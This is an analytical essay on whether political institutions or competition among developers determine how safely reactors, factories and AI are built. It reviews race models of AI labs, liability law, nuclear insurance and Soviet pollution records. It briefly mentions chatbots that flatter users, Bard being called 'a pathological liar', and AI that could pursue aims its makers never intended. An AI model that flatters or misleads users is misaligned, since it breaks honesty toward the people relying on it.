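# Do political institutions or market structure determine how safely advanced technology is developed?

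## What the question asks and how it could be answered

Reactors, rockets, vaccines and artificial intelligence (AI) can all harm people who had no say in building them. Some developers of these technologies take great care and others take very little, and people have long disagreed about why. The economic explanation is that developers competing for customers and investors skimp on precautions, which cost money and take time. The political explanation is that care depends, in companies and ministries alike, on who may inspect the work, who may speak about it and who can stop it. If competition makes developers careless, then merging them, or taking them all into public hands, should make them safer. If care depends on inspection, a public takeover could leave the danger unchanged, or increase it by making the inspector and the developer parts of the same government.

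### The dispute over AI

In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a cover story for the American socialist magazine *Jacobin*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) summed up the economic explanation as "capitalism versus humanity". The firm that ships a more capable model collects the revenue, while the danger falls on everybody, so firms press on, "externalizing risks the rest of us never agreed to bear". Lovely's clearest example is Google's chatbot Bard. Alarmed by rival products built on OpenAI's technology, Google declared a "code red", revised how much risk it would accept, and released Bard over the objections of staff, some of whom had called it "a pathological liar". Investors push firms the same way. A developer at a leading lab told Lovely that the people in charge want profit mostly to help them raise funds, but that investors then press for returns.

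The framing has since reached Congress. The Nation (2026) quoted Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had just proposed a national moratorium on new data centres with Senator Bernie Sanders: "We must choose humanity over profit." Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) describes Lovely's later book, *Obsolete*, as treating the replacement of human workers as a problem of political economy. In a scholarly version of the argument, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that an economy devoted to endless growth gives AI developers incentives ("competition, profit, speed") that conflict with safety. They suggest turning the labs into non-profits, nationalising them, or founding an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. Non-profit labs could still race each other, whereas a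 single international laboratory would end the race, at least among its members.

Readers of Lovely's article countered with the example of the Soviet Union, which was not capitalist yet built nuclear and biological weapons. In 1980 it spent a larger share of its output on research and development than the United States, Japan or Germany did. The Chernobyl reactor explosion and the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk give little reason to think it was more careful than capitalist countries. Readers also cited China, where state priorities drive much of the AI industry. The philosopher David Chalmers had already told Lovely in an interview that socialist societies would also face strong pressure to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at almost any intellectual task.

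One reader thought capitalism does at least make AI arrive sooner. Whoever owns the computers keeps the income from them, and so has a reason to buy more. The officials of a planned economy could decide to spend a fifth of national output on computers, but they would gain little from it personally. The critic who had raised the Soviet case agreed about the speed, but thought the difference was too small to make intervening in the economic system useful.

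Lovely replied that the article described the world as it is, in which the leading labs are all corporations. A firm maximises profit, while a government has to weigh growth and military advantage against stability and popular support, so a government has more reason to hesitate over a technology that could put much of the population out of work. A government is also more likely to pay to reduce a risk to the wider public, whereas a firm would pass the risk on.

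Neither side's evidence settles much. Soviet planning removed market competition at home, but the Soviet Union was still in an arms race with the United States, so its record cannot show that competition is harmless. Rivalry between states may work much like rivalry between firms. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could gradually lose influence to AI, cites Allan Dafoe's argument that economic and military competition both constrain large-scale outcomes, even where everyone is free to make non-competitive choices for a while. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, groups "AI developers or state-like actors" together in its definition of an AI race.

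Lovely's reply has a different weakness. A government weighs popular support only if the public can withdraw it, and it will spend money on protecting outsiders mainly where they can learn about the danger and put pressure on the government. These conditions depend on elections, courts and newspapers. So the best argument for trusting a government over a firm rests on political institutions, which is roughly what the critics wanted to discuss.

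### What "capitalism" bundles together

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, divide complaints about AI into two kinds. Some are technological, such as models mixing up facts or being fooled by stupid tricks. Others come from incentives, such as who pays for the energy. Their example is an AI assistant for a doctor. Depending on market incentives, the same software could give the doctor more time with each patient, or the managers of the practice could give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors.

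Technical problems can be hard to separate from commercial ones. Schneier and Sanders class flattery by chatbots as a technological problem, but they attribute it to developers' choice to train models that please users, which seems commercially motivated. Better incentives would not solve the engineering problems, either. A commenter on *The left should start taking AI capabilities seriously* observed that a democratically governed AI could still be misaligned, that is, pursue aims its makers never intended.

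Their own counterexample to the American labs is Apertus, a model that Swiss funding agencies, universities and supercomputing centres built as a public good. Switzerland is also a capitalist country, so the difference in this case is who owns the model, and "capitalism" is too coarse a term to capture that.

This report distinguishes four terms. *Market structure* means how many developers compete, how concentrated the market is, and how far developers' income depends on winning customers. *Ownership* means whether a developer belongs to private investors, a state, or a non-profit or mutual body. Ownership and market structure can vary independently. For example, a private electricity company can hold a local monopoly, and a state airline can compete with private airlines for passengers. *Political institutions* are the lasting rules and bodies that determine who may make decisions and who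 may inspect, publicise, stop or punish them. They include legislatures, courts, regulators, press freedom and elections. *Central planning* is a system in which the state sets output targets and allocates resources, and prices play little part.

*Safety* means a low probability and low severity of accidental or uncontrolled harm to workers and outsiders during development and use. This definition covers a leak from a bomb factory but not the deliberate use of the bomb. An *externality* is a cost that a decision imposes on people other than the decision-makers. Economists' usual example is a firm that pollutes a river, but a plant director who skips repairs to meet a state target also imposes an externality on the neighbouring town.

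The Hungarian economist János Kornai, who lived under both socialism and capitalism, drew similar distinctions. *The System Paradigm Revisited* (Kornai, 2016) defines capitalism as a system in which private ownership dominates, markets do most of the coordinating, and the ruling political group upholds both. The definition does not include elections, so Hitler's Germany and Churchill's Britain both count as capitalist. Kornai also leaves out repression because it has occurred under both systems. He classifies countries separately as democracies, autocracies or dictatorships. Nearly all of the 47 post-socialist countries were capitalist by the time he wrote, but only a tenth of their total population lived in democracies.

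Capitalism therefore exists under every kind of government, so we can compare capitalist countries that have different political institutions. Socialism doesn't allow the same comparison, because Kornai's definition of the socialist system includes rule by a Communist Party, and no country in that category combined central planning with competitive elections. Kornai calls the arrival of the socialist system a "laboratory experiment" and likens it to a neurological case in which researchers knew which part of a patient's brain an accident had damaged. This analogy overstates what we can learn about safety, because the Soviet Union lacked private owners, market competition, free elections and a free press all at once, and we cannot tell from its accident record alone which absence did the harm.

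### Three versions of the claim

The claim that institutions matter more than markets can mean three things. To separate them, let H be the expected harm from a technology, M the strength of market competition among its developers, and I the strength of the institutions that inspect and stop those developers.

The institutions-only claim is that H = a − bI, where a and b are positive constants. M does not appear in the equation, so merging five competing developers into one would not change H unless the merger also changed who inspects them.

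The interaction claim is that institutions and market structure both matter and each alters the other's effect: H = a − bI + cM − dMI, with c and d also positive. One more unit of competition adds c − dI to the harm. Suppose two firms are each tempted to skip a month of tests. If no one checks, the firm that skips them gets to market first. But if an inspector can bar an untested product from sale, skipping the tests gains nothing, and competition does little damage. With strong enough institutions, c − dI could be negative, so that more competition reduces harm, for instance where published safety records lead customers to the more careful firm.

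According to the feedback claim, the market structure of this decade shapes the political institutions of the next. Lobbying is the most obvious way this could happen. Writing in Jacobin, Lovely blamed a pressure campaign by the technology industry for the California governor's veto of SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. The veto followed the campaign, but that does not prove the campaign caused it. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* argues more generally that the public cannot hold the industry to account unless it confronts the power of the big technology firms. Others think AI itself could strengthen the effect. Carvalho (2025) explores an unlikely but extreme outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy so much that democratic institutions break. Butterick, in *Extinction-level capitalism*, thinks AI could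 do the damage by amplifying the existing concentration of capital, even if it works properly and nobody intends harm.

The feedback claim complicates the usual advice about racing. A merger that leaves fewer developers may reduce the pressure to rush, but it could also weaken the regulator, because a concentrated industry has more money for lobbying and fewer members who must agree on what to ask for.

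### Comparisons that could separate them

Suppose a country has both private and state-owned plants of the same type, under the same laws and the same inspectors. If the private plants have clearly more accidents, inspection alone does not determine safety. If the records match, the institutions-only claim gains some support, though less than it seems. The private plants may be monopolies, so the comparison would test the effect of ownership but not of competition. Inspectors may also be more lenient with plants their own government owns, so the two groups may not face equally strict inspection.

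Researchers could instead compare state-owned plants in a democracy with state-owned plants in a dictatorship, so that the political system varies but the type of owner doesn't. A large gap would show that state ownership by itself guarantees very little about safety. But all three claims predict a gap, so this comparison measures how much institutions matter, not whether market structure also matters. Testing the interaction claim requires four groups: competitive and sheltered industries, each under strong and weak inspection. The claim is right if competition adds many accidents under weak inspection but few under strong inspection.

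Researchers can also study reforms that change either political institutions or market structure but not both. A government may privatise an industry and keep the old inspectorate, or create a new inspectorate and leave the owners alone. The country, the workforce and most of the equipment stay the same, which removes many rival explanations. But governments often reform after a disaster, when managers are already frightened and the accident rate would probably have fallen anyway. Comparison with a similar industry that wasn't reformed gives some idea of what would have happened without the reform.

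Feedback is the hardest to detect, and it can make the other tests misleading. If competition makes firms lobby, and lobbying weakens inspectors, a researcher who compares only industries with equally strong inspectors will find that competition does no harm, because the comparison excludes the harm done by weakening inspection. The institutions-only claim and the feedback claim both predict this result. Researchers can distinguish the two claims only with records over many years that show whether the market or the regulator changed first.

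Informal comparisons tend to vary several factors at once. For example, the sociologist Charles Perrow (2011) judged that nuclear plants seemed safer in Europe, where the state usually runs the industry, than in the United States and Japan, which had private owners and weak regulators. That may well be true, but either side of the dispute could cite it, because both ownership and regulation differ between the two groups.

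### Why the evidence is thin

Serious accidents are rare, so counting them is an unreliable way to compare safety. Suppose two countries each run 50 plants for ten years. In the first, each plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a major accident per year; in the second, the chance is 1 in 1,000. Although the second country is ten times as dangerous, there is about a 58% chance that neither has a major accident in the decade. Researchers can study smaller, more common events, such as injuries or unplanned shutdowns, but these may not have the same causes as catastrophes.

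Accidents are also harder to count in some countries than in others, which biases comparisons between them. Without a free press and independent courts to expose accidents, a government can hide them, as the Soviet government did at Sverdlovsk. Raw totals therefore make secretive countries look safer than they are, and a country that frees its press may suddenly appear more dangerous. Deaths are a better measure than near misses because they are harder to conceal, although censors have concealed deaths too.

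Wealth is a further complication. Rich countries can afford better equipment and better-trained staff, and many of them are also democracies with market economies, so in a simple comparison between countries, the effects of wealth on safety may look like effects of elections or markets.

The technology itself also matters. Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that some systems are accident-prone whatever their managers intend, because their parts interact in complex ways and are so tightly coupled that one failure spreads before anyone can step in. Extra safeguards can add to the complexity and create new kinds of accident. On this view, a coal mine and a reactor would have different safety records even under identical owners and inspectors. That is a good reason to compare mines with mines and reactors with reactors, and to be careful about applying results from either to AI.

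## How competition between developers affects spending on safety

A developer has limited staff, computers and time, so the more it uses to finish sooner, the less it has for safety. Whoever finishes first takes most of the gain, but if the technology causes a catastrophe, everyone suffers, including the developers that finished later. Each developer therefore bears all the disadvantages of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit, so rivals may all take less care than any of them would like.

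Economists and AI researchers study this problem with race models, in which rivals divide their effort between speed and safety and the first to finish gains most. Researchers can use these models to study what affects how much developers skimp on safety, but not to measure how much real developers skimp. They disagree about whether mergers, openness or greater danger would make rivals more careful.

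### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that many later papers build on. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

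The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth se, so the team's expected gain is εse/μ. Its own AI also becomes more likely to cause a disaster, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = μ/(en), or full safety if μ is larger than en.

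When μ and e are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. More teams raise the risk because a team with little chance of winning expects that any disaster will probably be someone else's, so its own carelessness changes little. Halving e, the enmity between teams, eliminates the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five. A high μ also reduces the risk, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains little, but μ depends mostly on the technology.

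In the model, information about capabilities can, surprisingly, increase the risk. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the best team always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead over the second-best team allows. With two teams and the same values of μ and e, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks while strong ones are careful. Adding teams can then reduce the risk if skill matters enough, because a weak team becomes less likely to win.

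*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) finds that when luck helps decide the race, publishing developers' capabilities is often safer than keeping them private. Rivals that discover they are far apart feel less pressure to cut corners, and this often outweighs the danger that close rivals cut them. The paper traces the contrary result, that knowledge of rivals makes the race more dangerous, to the extreme assumption that even a tiny lead settles it. Under that assumption, forcing developers to publish what their systems can do would make the race worse.

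### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Each of n rivals puts a share x of its effort into speed and the rest into safety. A rival's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total speed, and if it wins, it causes a catastrophe with probability x. Winning safely is worth V. A catastrophe causes a loss D, and each rival bears a fraction k of that loss, whoever caused it.

Suppose all the rivals have chosen the same x, and one of them considers going slightly faster. Its chance of winning rises at the rate (n − 1)/(n²x), and a win is worth V(1 − x) on average, because only a safe win pays. Winning in another rival's place doesn't change the chance of catastrophe, since that rival would have taken the same risk. The cost of going faster is that the developer's own win becomes more dangerous. It wins with probability 1/n, and a catastrophe then costs it V + kD, the lost prize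 plus its part of the loss. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

V(1 − x)(n − 1)/(n²x) = (V + kD)/n

Solving for x gives:

x = V(n − 1) / (V(2n − 1) + kDn)

Because all the rivals take the same risk, x is also the overall probability of catastrophe. With V = 1 and D = 10, it comes to:

| Number of rivals | k = 0.1 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

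Merging five rivals into two lowers the risk from 0.29 to 0.20. Keeping all five but making each count the whole loss as its own lowers it to 0.07. The merger removes nine percentage points of risk when k is low but only about two when k is high, which fits the interaction claim that institutions alter the effect of competition. However, the merger cuts the risk by roughly a third in both cases.

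The numbers depend heavily on the example's assumptions. It assumes that speed has no social value and only helps a developer beat rivals, so a lone developer takes no risk. In reality, an earlier vaccine saves lives and a slow company can run out of money, so a monopolist would take some risks too. The example also assumes that only the winner can cause a catastrophe.

### Whether fewer rivals would help

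Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, give the more common answer, that development is safer with fewer rivals. In their model, firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

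They also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only when the market is below a critical size. Above that size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, yet the firms race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, that a firm that stays out will still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

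The effect of extra resources on safety also reverses at this market size. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, they can also make it safer, because each firm can do more safety work alongside its work on capabilities, but in a crowded market they make it more dangerous. A government that restricts computing power could therefore do harm if only a few developers remain. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that are left. The three also see some merit in a cautious public competitor.

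*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how the number of competing labs could affect speed and risk in one scenario. Three labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Two labs take almost 28 months, with a 53% chance, while four or five take under 15 months, with an 81% chance. If all three labs had to follow the common pace that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance. Gan took the 75% figure from another group's scenario as an assumption, and set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The results therefore illustrate how competition affects speed and risk in the model, and are not predictions.

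Gan also separates two reasons for racing. The chance of catastrophe would be 12% if arriving early didn't help a lab win the prize, and 33% if the labs still competed for the prize but each counted all the danger from its own research instead of a third of it. Requiring safety work has a smaller effect. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance falls only to 54%, partly because the labs respond by racing faster.

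Polborn, one of the three economists, had earlier reached a nearly opposite conclusion about how the number of developers affects safety. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), Polborn also finds that a single developer is safest, but that developers can be most reckless when there are two of them, and that adding more rivals makes everyone more careful. This holds when the developers fear catastrophe much more than they want to win.

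The results differ because of who can cause the catastrophe in each model. In the worked example only the winner can, so a developer that will probably lose has little reason to be careful. In Polborn's model the least restrained technology endangers everyone, whether or not its developer wins. A developer with many competitors that loosens its restraints therefore adds the full risk but gains only a small chance of winning. Emery and colleagues think that AI systems that lose the race could also do significant harm. If they are right, merging five labs into two might not reduce the danger, although merging them into one still could.

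In Polborn's model, the player who most wants to win determines how careful everyone else is, because being more careful would only lower the others' chances of winning. Inspecting some players would then achieve little if the most reckless one escaped inspection.

### Whether greater danger stops a race

A large enough danger might be expected to frighten everyone into stopping. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it need not. Two states can each deploy AGI, and the first to do so pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and the leader gains V. Otherwise both states lose D. In the simplest version, where the follower gets no share of the prize, the two expect:

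Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

A state faces the same expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, whether it leads or follows, so that loss doesn't affect which it chooses. Here π is the probability of avoiding catastrophe and D is the damage if one occurs. Leading is better than following whenever πV is greater than I, where V is the value of leading safely and I is the investment required. But the leader gains overall only if πV is greater than I + (1 − π)D. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where each state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. For example, if I = 1, π = 0.5 and D = 10, each state deploys once V passes 2, although deployment is worthwhile only when V passes 12. Doubling D raises the second threshold to 22 without changing the first.

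Greater danger can speed up the race when a state believes its own system is safer than its rival's, because the state then has more reason to go first. Sharing the benefits would help, because a state that expects a good part of them even if it comes second has less reason to rush.

Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one state waits, its rival deploys anyway with the same risk, so waiting offers no protection. If waiting could persuade the rival to wait as well, the size of the catastrophe would matter.

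*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change their pace of development at any time. Danger arises when the more advanced firm gets ahead of a safety threshold, which rises steadily, as safety research might. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses purely out of self-interest to let safety catch up. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

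The firms must be able to see whether their rivals have stopped, though. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would probably advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use this exchange to introduce a model in which stopping is permanent. If a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes, even though they would have stopped if they could have watched each other. A firm also won't stop if it thinks its rival never will.

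Besides finding faults, an inspector who reports on every developer could assure each of them that the others had slowed down, without changing the number of competitors. Competition law may hinder an agreement to slow down, and the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wants policymakers to clarify when AI companies may coordinate on safety.

### Firms and states

None of these models requires developers to be privately owned. Tan's players are states, Emery and colleagues allow for either firms or states, and Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China. Polborn begins with the American and German atomic bomb projects of the Second World War, which were not competing for customers.

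Some physicists on the American atomic bomb project feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled thinking at first that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to run that risk. He later decided to accept a chance of up to about three in a million, and the project continued after calculations put it slightly lower. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty was whether the scientists were using the right model. The race with Germany only partly explains why the project went ahead. Emery and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that it continued to take unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose.

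The models describe rivalry, so a change of owner affects the outcome only if it also changes n, V or k. A government that nationalised all its AI labs would end the race between them but not the race with foreign labs. It might also value winning more than the private owners did. In the worked example with k = 0.1, two national projects that valued winning four times as highly as the firms would take a risk of 0.29, the same as five competing firms.

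### Who pays for the damage

The law largely determines k. If courts make a developer compensate the people it harms, it has to count their losses as its own. Unlike the loss from a shared catastrophe, liability falls only on the developer responsible. Suppose the winner in the worked example owes L if it causes a catastrophe, and the other rivals lose nothing. Then x = V(n − 1)/((2n − 1)(V + L)). With V = 1, L = 1 and five rivals, the risk is 0.22, compared with 0.29 when every rival loses 1 whoever is at fault. The risk is lower under liability because liability makes winning less attractive, which a loss shared by all rivals does not do.

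Bankruptcy limits the effect of liability. A company cannot pay out more than it has, and limited liability protects its shareholders' other wealth. If a company worth $5 billion causes $100 billion of damage, it bears at most 5% of the loss, and it would lose no more if the damage were ten times as great. Liability therefore deters the worst accidents least, and nobody could enforce it after an accident that killed everyone.

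Tan proposes making developers hand over capital before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong. To eliminate the suicide region, the liability would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe to one player, which Tan admits no company or state could afford. A smaller sum would still discourage some reckless deployments. But the scheme works only if the certifier is competent and independent, so it depends on political institutions as well as money.

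Legislators can also lower k deliberately. In 1957 the United States Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limits liability for nuclear accidents, partly to compensate victims and partly to encourage the industry. Dubin and Rothwell (1987) describe the rules at the time in *Preparing for the Improbable*. Private insurers covered the first $160 million of damage to outsiders. The owners of all the country's reactors then contributed equally, up to $5 million per reactor, or about $500 million in total. Above roughly $660 million, the plant's owner, builders and suppliers were not liable. If a reactor had caused $10 billion of damage, its owner would have contributed $5 million on top of its insurance, the same as a careful utility elsewhere in the country. Congress has since raised these amounts.

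Dubin and Rothwell calculated how these payments would affect the installation of new safety equipment. Regulators had required the equipment after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, but had set no deadline. With the $5 million payment, an average utility would wait 3.8 years to install it. Raising the payment to $65 million for everyone would shorten the wait only to 3.6 years, but a 30% discount for utilities that installed the equipment would shorten it to 1.7. When every utility pays the same amount, each has little reason to hurry, because most of the accidents it might have to pay for would happen at other utilities' reactors. These results come from a model with assumed costs and accident probabilities, so comparing them is more informative than the exact times.

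### When markets punish accidents

A developer may lose a lot from an accident even if nobody sues, because customers can leave, insurers can charge more, and shareholders can lose their money. On this view, a firm that depends on selling its product has a strong reason to avoid accidents, and competition strengthens that reason by giving customers other firms to buy from.

The accident at Three Mile Island offers some evidence that the risk of losing money gives owners a reason to spend on safety. Dubin and Rothwell note that it may have cost the plant's owner, General Public Utilities, more than it cost the public. The clean-up alone cost an estimated $1 billion, and the company had to borrow to buy replacement electricity. State regulators also stopped it from earning a return on the plant, so it could not charge customers for the interest and dividends on that investment. Dubin and Rothwell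 also found that utilities whose reactors had suffered more equipment failures and operating errors installed a new control-room safety display sooner, as one would expect if owners worry about their own losses.

But the regulators decided how much of the loss the company bore. If they had let it charge customers for the whole loss, it would have had less reason to prevent the accident. Customers of a local monopoly can't easily go elsewhere, so a political body had to impose losses that customers might have imposed in a competitive market. American reactors later sold to competitive power companies allow a more direct test of whether customers can impose such losses themselves.

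The insurers' record is also mixed. They charged about $800,000 a year for an average reactor, with a discount of up to 20% or a surcharge of up to 30% depending on its safety performance. The least safe owners could therefore pay about $400,000 a year more than the safest, but utilities could usually pass premiums on to their customers, which weakened the incentive. The insurers may have been more worried than the government. Dubin and Rothwell estimated that the premiums implied an accident probability at least thirty times the regulator's figure, unless the insurance was very expensive to run.

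These penalties work only if people find out about an accident, know who caused it, and still have a choice afterwards. They should work better against the maker of a faulty chatbot than against a firm whose system gives it control of the whole market, because a firm with no competitors has less need of its customers' trust. Governments are large customers too, and CNAS wants them to use their purchases to demand safe and secure AI. But a government in a race with a foreign rival may be more interested in buying the fastest system.

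## How central planning affects spending on safety

In theory, a planned economy removes both causes of carelessness in the race models. It has one developer instead of several rivals, and the whole public owns that developer, so no outsiders bear its costs. According to *Environmental Problems Under Socialism* (Hill, 1992), the economist Oskar Lange similarly argued in the 1930s that socialism would account for all costs much better than capitalism, so externalities would be small. Official Soviet doctrine went further, holding that abolishing private capital had eliminated externalities. *Policy Alternatives in Soviet Environmental Protection* (Ziegler, 1981) reports that most Soviet writers nevertheless admitted that the interests of ministries and factories could conflict with those of the country.

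Pollution offers the best test of this expectation, because factories pollute every day, while disasters like Chernobyl are rare.

### A year at a Soviet factory

Bonuses often came to a third or half of a factory director's salary, and they depended mainly on physical output. Ziegler found that nobody earned a bonus for protecting the environment. From 1979, a director who failed to carry out environmental plans lost at least a quarter of any bonus, which might be a twelfth to an eighth of salary, but one who violated the national economic plan could lose the whole bonus. A director who couldn't meet both plans therefore had good reason to miss the environmental one.

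A Soviet factory director who wanted to clean waste water properly often needed 20–30% of the factory's investment fund to do it. Construction firms had their own targets and built priority projects first, so clean-up money often went unspent. The CIA's *Environmental Protection in the Soviet Union* (1985) reports that coal enterprises spent only 48% of their allocation for air-pollution control between 1976 and 1980. Installing pollution controls didn't always reduce pollution. At a cement plant in Semipalatinsk, pollution rose for three years after the plant installed them, because managers pushed production beyond what the equipment could handle.

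Fines for violations were small. Sanitary inspectors could fine an official 50 to 100 roubles and an enterprise 500. A factory that ruined a hectare of farmland with an illegal dump risked a fine of at most 100 roubles, whereas one that built on the same hectare with permission owed 6,940 roubles in compensation. The state also largely paid the fines itself. By some accounts, they came out of profits that the factory would otherwise have handed to the state, while Hill writes that managers included them in the budget they received from their ministry.

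Kornai calls this protection the soft budget constraint, the position of an organisation that expects to be rescued from its losses. The OECD's *Taxation and Environment in European Economies in Transition* (1994) attributes the failure of pollution charges under planning to it, because enterprises that could not go bankrupt paid the charges and went on polluting. If the state covers a share r of a fine F, the enterprise pays (1 − r)F. When r is close to 1, even a large fine has little effect. Unlike limited liability, a soft budget constraint protects against small losses too.

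However, a factory that can count on a rescue should also be able to afford pollution control, because the state will cover that cost too. The unspent funds suggest that directors lacked labour, materials and time more than money. A rescue could cover a factory's losses, but it could not replace the output lost while workers installed filters. The soft budget constraint therefore explains why fines failed, but directors neglected pollution control because they had to meet output targets.

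Soviet factories and farms paid nothing for most of the water, land and minerals they used, so they had no financial reason to economise. Hill traces this to the Marxist theory that value comes from labour, which implies that untouched resources have no cost. The government introduced a water charge for industry in 1979 but exempted agriculture, which used about half the water and wasted half of what it took for irrigation. Even valuable waste could be hard to sell. A chemical plant in the Krasnoyarsk region released fluorine into the air for more than five years while it waited for permission to sell it to another department of the same ministry.

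### Ministries as owners and inspectors

The Soviet state was in practice a collection of ministries with separate targets, rather than the single owner of socialist theory, so one ministry could impose externalities on another. In Soviet Georgia, builders took sand from the Black Sea beaches to make concrete. By 1960 the Soviet Union's Black Sea beaches had shrunk by an estimated half, and resort hotels had collapsed. The ministry that ran the resorts bore the loss, and Hill points out that it had no formal way to pay the builders to stop.

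The ministry that exploited a resource was also mainly responsible for protecting it, which the CIA compares to "putting the fox in charge of the henhouse". Other inspectors had little power. In 1983 government teams twice ordered a fertiliser plant on the river Dnestr to strengthen a dam that held chemical waste. The managers ignored them, and in September the dam burst, killing more than 2,200 tonnes of fish and leaving large cities without drinking water for several weeks. That year the state environmental committee closed 71 production lines for pollution violations, but only for an average of a week each.

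People who spoke out about hazards could be punished. A doctor who screened residents of Iskitim, a Siberian city with several cement factories, found that 40% had some degree of silicosis, a lung disease caused by dust. After the doctor told the city's party committee and kept pressing for action, the authorities transferred the doctor to another job. The CIA took many of these cases from the Soviet press and from interviews with emigrants, so the cases probably overrepresent the worst conduct. But the fines and the division of responsibilities were official policy.

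### Whether capitalist countries did any better

The American economist Marshall Goldman argued in a 1970 *Science* article, "The Convergence of Environmental Disruption", that centrally planned and market economies did much the same environmental damage. His *Externalities and the race for economic growth in the USSR* (1972) applied the concept of externalities to the Soviet economy, and *The Spoils of Progress* identified rapid industrial growth, rather than the form of government, as the main cause of the damage.

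Goldman (1988), in *The Development of Environmental Policies*, explains why the Soviet and American systems might behave alike. Soviet production officials opposed a strong environmental agency because it would make their quotas harder to meet, much as American manufacturers opposed one because it would reduce their profits. In 1970 Goldman met the deputy minister responsible for the paper mills that were polluting Lake Baikal, who reminded him of American manufacturers in similar trouble. But Goldman also saw an important difference, which was that the American Environmental Protection Agency had acquired the power to order a stop and its nearest Soviet equivalent had not. It took the second most powerful man in the Politburo to get a decision to close a plant at Baikal. Goldman's argument is therefore evidence against blaming capitalism for pollution, but it doesn't show that institutions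 are unimportant.

Later figures suggest that planned economies polluted more per unit of output. Hill reports that Czechoslovakia used about three times as much energy per unit of output as the average Western country, and that manufacturing in the former Soviet republics used about four times as much as in the United States. According to Mote's *The Lowest Priority*, the Soviet Union emitted 13 times as much airborne particle pollution per dollar of output as the European Union, and two to three times as much of other air pollutants. These ratios are uncertain because officials set Soviet prices, which makes the value of Soviet output hard to estimate. Mote puts the Soviet economy at an eighth the size of the American one, which is a low estimate, and underestimating output overstates pollution per unit.

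The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union spent about 1.1% of its national output on the environment, compared with 1.4% in West Germany and 1.8% in the United States.

Goldman could still be right about the total damage, because a country that pollutes more per unit of output but produces less can end up with similar air. At the start of the transition, Hughes's *Are the Costs of Cleaning Up Eastern Europe Exaggerated?* found that general exposure to the main pollutants in Eastern Europe was not high by Western standards, apart from some severely damaged areas.

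The Aral Sea was one of the worst cases. In 1960 it was larger than any of the North American Great Lakes except Superior. Soviet planners wanted the country to grow its own cotton, so they diverted most of the water from the two rivers that fed the sea. By the late 1980s it had lost 40% of its area and 66% of its volume. Twenty of its 24 native fish species had disappeared, along with a fishery that had employed 60,000 people in the 1950s, and storms carried salt off the exposed seabed. Goldman describes a cost-benefit analysis in which economists concluded that the cotton was worth the loss of the sea, because exporting it would earn foreign currency. An owner that weighs every cost can still choose to destroy a sea if it places a low enough value on the fishery, and the fishermen could not challenge that value in court or through an election.

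### When planners did reduce pollution

Tang's *Post-Socialist Transition and the Environment* (1993) offers some evidence in favour of planning. It compares twenty years of sulphur dioxide records from market and planned economies. The planned economies polluted more because they used energy inefficiently, but central coordination was quite effective at reducing their emissions, particularly in the early stages of pollution control. This is plausible, since the first reductions are usually the easiest and a central authority can order many factories to make them at once.

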